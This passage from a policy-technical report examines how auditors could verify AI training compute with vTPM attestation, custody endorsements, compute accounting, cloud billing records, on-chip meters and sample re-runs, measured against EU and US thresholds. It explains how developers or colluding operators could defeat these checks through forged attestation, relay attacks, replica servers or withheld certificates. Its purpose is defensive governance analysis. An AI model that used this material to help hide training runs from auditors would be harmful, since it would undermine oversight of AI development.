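A physical attack that reveals a developer's model weights seriously harms the developer, but the auditor's record of how the model was trained remains as accurate as before. If the attack reveals an attestation key, the auditor can no longer tell the processor's reports from ones forged by the person who took the key.

This failure also affects a vTPM. In SVSM-vTPM, the vTPM's identity depends on a single AMD report. Someone who can sign as the processor can forge that report with the approved launch measurement, the right privilege level and the digest of an endorsement key made on a laptop. The forged report passes every check, although no protected vTPM exists. The forger could then put anything in the registers, the log and the signed dataset hash.

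*Physical integrity* describes how the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification still gave it the highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that report, but a forger could just as easily have copied the expected values.

The usual additions, a fresh nonce and an external witness, don't prevent forgery once the key has leaked. The nonce shows that a signature is recent, but the forger can sign too. The witness stores the hashes of a fictitious log as reliably as those of a true one. If investigators later learn when the key leaked, though, the witness's records can show which statements it received before then. For a leak on day 12 of a 30-day run, they can keep the evidence deposited in the first 11 days. Without a date, they have to discard everything that depends on that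 key.

Intel and AMD machines differ in which keys a physical attacker could reach. Sakurai explains that Intel's TEEs hold the attestation key in main memory, where such an attacker can reach it. AMD's security processor holds its own signing key, but SVSM-vTPM keeps the vTPM's attestation key in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. An attacker who can read that memory may be able to take the vTPM's key without needing AMD's. The auditor would then receive a genuine AMD report for a real vTPM, followed by false quotes signed with that vTPM's key. This is an inference from where the keys are stored, and it would apply to any vTPM inside a confidential VM.

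A bug in the TPM software could have a similar result without physical access. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a 2026 flaw in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code that could let a local attacker with high privileges falsify attestation keys. SVSM-vTPM uses Microsoft's reference implementation of the TPM standard, so an auditor who approves a vTPM build should check whether it needs the fix.

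The chip maker's certificate ties each processor key to a single chip, so a developer who claimed to have used 250 processors would need 250 stolen keys to forge all the reports. That would stop most outsiders, but a company that owns the processors can reach every one of them. It may not need all the keys, since a single falsely attested machine could feed undeclared data into the whole training run.

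### Who vouches for the building?

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, urge TEE designers to include physical access in the threat model. They consider full protection unlikely in the near term because it would need new hardware, so they suggest that cloud companies publish their processors' identifiers. A verifier could then tell whether a report came from a known cloud or from a server elsewhere.

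*Proof of Cloud* develops this idea into a protocol with two versions. In the version for rented physical servers, the tenant or another party controls the host's software. A TPM chip measures that software at start-up and lets the vTPM use its attestation key only if the measurements match approved values. The confidential VM includes a hash of the same key in its Intel report. The provider certifies the TPM chip, so the auditor can trace the VM to a machine that the provider recognizes as its own.

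The protocol is meant to stop a *relay attack*, in which someone runs the confidential VM on their own server but presents TPM evidence from a real data center. The TPM quote would then carry a different key from the one in the VM's report. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud and formally proved that the protocol resists these attacks even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that the provider issues correct certificates and does not tamper with its own machines.

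The second version covers ordinary cloud VMs, where the provider both runs and certifies the vTPM. The evidence then depends on what the researchers call the provider's "operational integrity", which they acknowledge is a weaker guarantee. They argue that the provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack. This argument assumes that the provider is a disinterested third party. That is plausible if a cloud company rents 1,000 GPUs to a small developer, but a company training in-house on its own cloud may save billions of dollars or avoid a ban by deceiving the auditor.

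Intel's alternative, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is simpler. The platform's owner, or another issuer, signs a statement that a machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named company. Intel's hardware includes the same identifier in its attestation evidence, and the verifier checks that the two match. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. An endorsement lasts five years by default and has no built-in way to be revoked, so the paper recommends shorter periods.

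The long default matters because a colluding operator could take an endorsed machine out of the data center and go on producing valid evidence from it, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*. If the machine left one month after a five-year endorsement began, the evidence could remain valid for another four years and eleven months. The operator could end this early by updating its inventory, but a colluding operator has no reason to.

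Sakurai's TEE Anchor works in much the same way on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. An organization signs a certificate containing the identifier of each chip it manages, and the verifier checks that identifier against the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from somebody else's server does not help a forger, because the organization never certified that chip. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests. The organization can also revoke a certificate itself when it sells a machine or suspects an attack. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines.

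| Response | Who vouches for the machine | Against an outsider with their own server | Against a hostile data-center operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud*, rented physical server | The provider, by certifying the TPM chip | Detects a relayed report | Detects altered host software, but not physical tampering |
| *Proof of Cloud*, ordinary cloud VM | The provider, by certifying and running the vTPM | Detects a relayed report | No protection |
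| POE | The owner or another issuer | Detects an unendorsed machine | No protection if the operator is the issuer |
| TEE Anchor | The organization that manages the machine | Detects an uncertified chip | No protection if the operator is that organization |

Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs and helped design *Proof of Cloud*, acknowledges this limit. Its article *Mind the Gap*, which covers the paper's subject at greater length, explains that the aim is to formalize, rather than remove, the trust people already place in cloud providers.

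These endorsements can still help an auditor who trusts the cloud company more than the developer. With them, a developer that attacked a processor in its own office and forged reports would need the cloud company's help to present the work as a run in a commercial cloud. In the in-house case, however, the company that might forge the reports also signs the endorsements.

### Custody outside the operator's control

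The POE format allows a more independent arrangement, because the issuer of an endorsement doesn't have to be the machine's owner. A regulator or a treaty inspectorate could sign endorsements for machines that its own staff had examined. It would have to know that nobody had taken a machine's keys before the examination or tampered with the machine since.

A stolen key keeps working after the thief has removed the equipment and closed the server, but an inspector who arrives the next day may find nothing wrong. On Intel machines, a factory reset gives the platform a new identifier and makes endorsements of the old one useless, as *Physical integrity* explains. The inspector could therefore examine the machine, watch the reset, seal the case and only then endorse the new identifier.

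AMD has announced nothing equivalent to POE, according to the same essay, although an inspectorate could use TEE Anchor's certificates. A firmware update in the inspector's presence could replace a stolen AMD key, because the update changes the processor's attestation key and the new key cannot be derived from the old one. The update would not help if someone had obtained the chip's root secret, as Shen and Qin did on Milan.

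Similarly, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organizations separate from the paper of that name, keeps a shared registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members may require evidence such as visits by human witnesses and radio tags that reveal tampering. A majority of members must approve each addition, so a data-center operator cannot add its own machines alone.

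So far only the human witnesses are in operation, and *Physical integrity* warns that checking every processor in person does not scale. This objection is serious for a volunteer network but less so for an audit of one large run. If two inspectors spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 servers, they would need 500 person-hours, or about 12 weeks of work for one person. Keeping watch afterwards is harder, because a visit establishes which building a machine was in on one day, and a large training run lasts for weeks.

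Seals could show whether anyone had opened a server between visits, but inspectors would have to check many of them. Suppose someone has opened five of the 1,000 servers and cannot restore the seals. Inspectors who checked 100 servers at random would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal. They would have to check about 450 to raise that chance to 95 percent. If inspectors need to detect a small number of altered machines, checking every seal may be simpler than designing a sample.

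Electronic seals could report an opening at once, but the operator controls the building's power and network. If a seal stopped transmitting, it might have lost its connection, or the operator might have cut it off to hide an intrusion. Technicians also have to open servers that break down during a run. The custodian could attend each repair, or withdraw the endorsement until an inspector had reset and resealed the machine. Either rule would slow the developer down, and the second would leave work on the unsealed machine without acceptable evidence.

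Rezabek and colleagues propose a more permanent form of custody, in which an outside body certifies the location, and sensors detect anyone who reaches the hardware. They give Apple's private cloud as an example. Apple's version does not allow independent verification by third parties, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note, so it would not satisfy an auditor who distrusted the operator. For that auditor, the results of the controls would have to go to someone other than the company that owned the machines.

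The developer could also train in a building run by a company with no stake in the result. This custodian would control entry and hold the inventory, while the developer kept its remote access. That would separate the two roles that Asad and colleagues found in one company, but the developer might bribe the custodian, or a government might pressure it. According to the essay by the Ritual employee, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A treaty partner might therefore reject a custodian subject only to the other side's laws, even though these letters don't cover tampering with servers.

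The auditor may not need custody of every machine if it can repeat part of the work elsewhere. According to *Physical integrity*, having several operators run the same job improves integrity because one honest operator can reveal a false result. An independent data center could replay a random 1 percent of training steps, as Liu and Sharma do on the trainer's own accelerators. For a run of 720,000 accelerator-hours, that would take about 7,200 accelerator-hours on similar chips, plus the time to move the data.

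Adding operators weakens confidentiality, because each one that holds a secret could leak it. To replay the steps, the second data center would need the training data and copies of the model. The developer could require a TEE there too, but it would then have to trust the second operator not to attack the hardware. Even an honest developer might refuse to send its most valuable model to a data center it did not control.

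## Can an attested log show that no compute was left out?

Virtual TPMs provide no evidence about machines that never reported, so an attested log can't reveal servers that the operator left out. This matters little if a developer wants to prove that a run used certain chips, but a great deal if it wants to prove that no larger run took place.

To show that a run used 8,000 particular chips, the developer needs evidence only from those chips. If 50 of them fail to report, the developer can still show that the run used the other 7,950. But showing that no larger run took place requires evidence about every chip the developer could have used, and one unreported data center can make that claim false.

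A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold has to prove an upper limit on its compute, but attested hours establish only a minimum. Valid signatures on the work it reported cannot rule out additional work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the problem along similar lines. An auditor has to check that the declared uses of compute are accurately described and follow the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses on known or hidden clusters. A cheat only has to get past the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as that one. An auditor verifying a narrower claim needs fewer checks.

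| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs | What vTPMs could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| These chips worked on this run | Records from those chips | A signed record from each machine, including its GPUs' reports |
| The run used at least this much compute | The same records, with accurate times and chip counts | A signed log of the hours |
| The known data centers did no other large work | Records that cover nearly all the capacity of every known chip | Some of those records |
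| The developer did no other large work anywhere | All of the above, and a search for unknown chips | Nothing about the unknown chips |

### Matching certificates to capacity

Baker and colleagues propose *compute accounting* to find undeclared work on known chips. In the version that relies on the chips' own security features, protected system software signs a certificate for each workload. The certificate describes how the chips produced a result and how much compute they used, for example in GPU-hours. The auditor separately establishes how many chips the developer has and compares the two totals:

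`unexplained hours = known chips × hours in the period − hours on the certificates`

If the developer says that its chips ran almost continuously, it must hand over all its certificates to account for their capacity. If it withholds one, the rest will add up to less compute than it claimed to use.

Baker and colleagues list other ways to stop a developer from withholding certificates. A chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, hold them in memory that never loses power, or limit its own functions until someone confirms receipt. A vTPM could keep a similar count, but only for its own virtual machine, while an accelerator's count would cover every virtual machine that uses the accelerator.

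An auditor who added up vTPM logs would also have to check for double counting. If two virtual machines both list the same accelerator for the same 100 hours, their logs add up to 200 accelerator-hours, although the accelerator could have worked for only 100. The extra 100 hours could hide undeclared work on another accelerator. Each entry should therefore give the accelerator's identifier and the exact period. The GPU's attestation report can supply the identifier, but the approved software in the virtual machine has to supply the hours.

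### A month on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose the auditor knows that a developer has 10,000 accelerators, all available for 720 hours. Their capacity is 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The developer's certificates cover 6.9 million, so 0.3 million, or 4.2 percent, are missing. Suppose also that each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40 percent of a peak of 10^15. The missing hours could then have provided

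`300,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 4.3 × 10^23 operations`

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and pose systemic risk, unless the developer can rebut this. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, still contains this figure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

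| Accelerator-hours | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 million certified | 9.94 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 0.3 million missing | 4.3 × 10^23 | About one twenty-third |
| 7.2 million in total | 1.04 × 10^25 | Just above |

A separate model trained with the missing hours would be far below the 10^25 threshold. But the threshold applies to all the compute used to train one model, so if the missing hours went into the declared run, they pushed its total above 10^25. The same accounts are therefore enough to rule out a second run above the threshold on these chips during that month, but not to determine whether the declared run stayed below it.

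The missing hours could also have provided four times the compute needed to reach a lower threshold. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance briefings, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose in the EU once its training passes 10^23 operations.

The same percentage of unexplained capacity can also hide more work in a larger fleet. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes 6.9 million accelerator-hours. That is 96 percent of a month's capacity for 10,000 accelerators, but only 9.6 percent for 100,000. Over a year, it is 0.8 percent of the larger fleet's capacity. If an auditor let a company with 100,000 accelerators leave 4.2 percent of its capacity unexplained every month, the company could complete a run above the EU threshold in less than three months without the auditor noticing.

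### Why hours are not enough

The same chip can do very different amounts of work in an hour. Baker and colleagues say that utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload uses, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. A developer could therefore exaggerate how long its declared work took and use the leftover hours for undeclared work.

One of their remedies is to calculate how long the declared work would have taken if the developer had run it efficiently:

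`hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilization)`

In the example, the certified work is 9.94 × 10^24 operations, and each accelerator can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the auditor believes that 50 percent utilization was achievable, the declared work accounts for only 5.52 million accelerator-hours. The unexplained time grows from 0.3 million to 1.68 million accelerator-hours, enough for 3 × 10^24 operations at the higher utilization.

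This is a demanding standard for an honest developer. If its software reached only 40 percent utilization, it would appear to have hidden almost a quarter of its capacity. But assuming 50 percent is not extreme, since Baker and colleagues describe utilization around that level as common in training. They suggest that the auditor could help the developer become more efficient, but acknowledge that this would be politically difficult because it would transfer technology, possibly to a rival.

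An auditor might be able to narrow the uncertainty with sensors, by estimating the number of operations from the chips' power draw or by checking that power use over time matches the declared workload. Both methods need further research, because power draw also depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data and the temperature. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might find a way to finish a job in fewer hours without changing its physical pattern.

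A balanced total can also be false because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a developer could declare operations that never took place or declare the same work several times. The certificates would then cover all 7.2 million hours, even though the chips had spent some of them on a hidden project. Attested software makes this harder if the auditor has reviewed it. Otherwise, the auditor has to test whether the declared work happened.

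### Who counts the chips?

If the auditor's list contains 10,000 accelerators but the developer owns 10,500, the extra 500 can do 360,000 accelerator-hours of work in a month. That is more than the gap in the example, and it would not show up even if the certificates matched the known capacity exactly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends finding such chips by tracking them through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the chips' movements are easier to monitor. Looking for buildings is less reliable because new training methods let several data centers work on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could be combined. At the speed assumed above, one such site would pass 10^25 operations on its own in 58 days,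 so an auditor concerned with the EU threshold could not safely ignore it.

Even an on-site count can be wrong. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already shipped abroad. An auditor fooled by such replicas might record the accelerators as idle while they trained a model elsewhere.

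Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. The auditor could go further and ask each accelerator to sign a fresh number with its built-in key. A replica would fail this test unless someone relayed the request to the real chip.

Small omissions can also add up. In the example, the 300,000 uncertified hours and the 360,000 hours on unlisted chips would together provide 9.5 × 10^23 operations. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of omission below the overall limit, for instance at half of it.

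### Records from the cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues for using cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. According to Ansari, the paper describes it as "highly feasible" to draw on data that providers already collect for billing and fraud detection, such as chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout and power use. Ansari judges that regulators could use these records now.

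Avellar and Grunewald set out how an audit might work if US export rules came to limit the compute that foreign cloud companies could sell. The provider would use its allocation logs to calculate each customer's total:

`operations = peak per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators`

For the full month in the example, this gives 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000, or 1.04 × 10^25 operations. The provider would compare the total with the hours it had billed and report twice a year. If it couldn't measure utilization, it could use a default figure or an estimate based on power use.

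The case for this arrangement is strongest when the provider has no stake in the developer's result. A developer that withholds a vTPM's log still can't remove the invoices from the provider's records. If the certificates cover 6.9 million hours and the provider billed for 7.2 million, the auditor can see the discrepancy without inspecting the model or its data. The provider also has a reason to count every hour, since it loses money on any it misses. It can also suspend a customer who breaks the rules, which would be hard for a regulator to do directly.

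Reporting duties may also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a provider promptly reports a violation, the customer is probably responsible, whereas a failure to report may indicate that the provider is complicit. But the provider might simply have missed a violation that the customer hid well.

An honest provider still sees only its own machines. A customer can divide its work among several providers, or use chips in its own building. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help with work divided among providers, but not with work run on chips that the customer owns.

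The provider's records may be unreliable because it could collude with the developer, altering its allocation logs and issuing an invoice for 6.9 million hours. The invoice would then match the certificates because the same people had prepared both. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend partly on documents that the inspected party could falsify. They rate provider audits as only moderately effective because a sophisticated company could evade them.

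In the in-house case, the auditor has no invoice to compare and would need records from outsiders, such as the chip seller and the electricity supplier. Suppose each working accelerator uses one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. The cluster would then use 7,200 megawatt-hours in the month, including 300 during the missing hours. If the developer claimed that the chips were off during those hours, and this was true, the meter should show a total lower than 7,200.

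But an ordinary change in cooling could hide much of a 4 percent difference, and a meter for the whole building cannot show which program used the power. Ansari notes that no published study has established how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training. The electricity bill can expose a large lie about idle chips, but it probably cannot resolve a small discrepancy near a legal threshold.

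### Measuring at the accelerator

A meter on the accelerator would record work no matter which virtual machine requested it, even if the cloud provider wanted to hide it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that measures its own activity, for example in clock cycles, and signs the result with a private key. The auditor would no longer depend on the provider's records, but would have to trust the chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware developers, and trust that the chip resists tampering.

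A regulator whose own country designs the chips may accept this. Between rivals such as the United States and China, one side might suspect the supplier of helping the other. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips' security features are strong enough, and hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

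*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the checks to a separate processor. This "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all the data and instructions going in or out. It would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording how many operations contributed to the result.

The processors could combine these receipts from several devices into one that gives the total operations they contributed to a model. Another receipt could show only that the total was below an agreed limit, so the developer would not have to reveal the exact figure. To show that no larger run took place, the developer would combine receipts for all its work, prove that none of it contributed to such a run, and show that the operations added up to the capacity of its data centers. The guarantee processor could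 also certify that a chip had been idle or offline. A vTPM cannot certify this for an accelerator, because another virtual machine might be using it.

Petrie and colleagues intend the design for states that do not trust one another. The design would be open source, so everyone could inspect it, and all parties would have to be satisfied with the supply chain. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections and a registry of owners and locations. The auditor would therefore need to trust the cloud provider less but would still face the problem of physical custody.

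No finished system of this kind exists. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would avoid waiting for a new generation of accelerators, but the estimate excludes the time needed to install the devices and persuade rival governments to trust them.

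### Re-running a sample

The auditor can avoid trusting the provider or the developer's chips by repeating some of the declared work on a separate cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply and protect this cluster's hardware, while the developer watches the operators and controls what information leaves the room. The auditor could then be confident of the result without the developer having to reveal its model.

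Repeating 1 percent of the 6.9 million declared hours would take 69,000 accelerator-hours, or about a month on 96 similar accelerators. This cluster would be small compared with the developer's, but both sides would have to trust it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

Baker and colleagues write that the auditor must reproduce the declared results and also check that the developer could not have produced the records without doing the work. The auditor could make records harder to fake by requiring a verifiably random starting point and a random order for the training data. Some tests must cover the entire record, because a random sample might miss the few places where someone had joined two unrelated runs. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses, and a random order does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

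Re-running a sample cannot reveal an undeclared run, because the auditor has no record of that run to repeat. But it complements compute accounting by making it harder for a developer to account for missing hours with invented work.

| Proposal | Whom the auditor must trust | If the provider colludes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing and allocation records | The provider | The records may be false | Available now |
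| Meters on the chip | The chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware authors | Still useful if the chip resists tampering | Needs years of development |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | The open design, its supply chain and the enclosure | Still useful if the enclosure holds | Needs development and testing |
| Re-running samples | The separate cluster and those who secure it | Can expose false declarations, but not undeclared runs | Needs research and a cluster that both sides trust |

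vTPM logs would fit best alongside the provider's records, since both could be available without new accelerators. If the provider is independent, its bills can reveal hours missing from the logs, while the logs can show what software ran in the hours it billed. In the collusion case, the auditor would need one of the other methods, or a reliable count of the chips and continuous supervision of the building.

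### What the current rules require

The EU AI Act places the duty to report on a model's developer, which it confusingly calls the "provider". Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Because the duty can begin before the run reaches the threshold, the developer has to forecast its compute use as well as record it.

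The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. An undeclared internal run could therefore be a legal problem, but it would leave no public product for a regulator to notice.

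The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex in April, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would make compute accounting easier, because an auditor could tolerate a larger gap. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a hidden run would need 69 million accelerator-hours at the speed in the example, almost the entire monthly capacity of 100,000 accelerators.

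In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud infrastructure, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The example's cluster peaks at 10^19, a tenth of that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing as of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, although the government could attach conditions to a chip export license. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the government clearer authority. The twice-yearly compute reports that Avellar and Grunewald describe are a proposal, but an existing program for approved data centers, Validated End Users, does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports. Such inventories could help an auditor count chips,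 but they don't show what the chips did.

The United Kingdom relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ansari judged in April 2026 that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check the compute figures companies reported.

None of the proposals compared here uses a vTPM to prove that a company has declared all its compute. Ansari's list of 20 hardware mechanisms includes TEEs but not vTPMs, and Avellar and Grunewald mention a TPM only for storing the keys that chips would use to prove their location. Article 51 sets its threshold in operations without naming a device to measure them. A developer could submit vTPM logs to support its compute figure, but the regulator would need a chip count from another source before treating that figure as a maximum.
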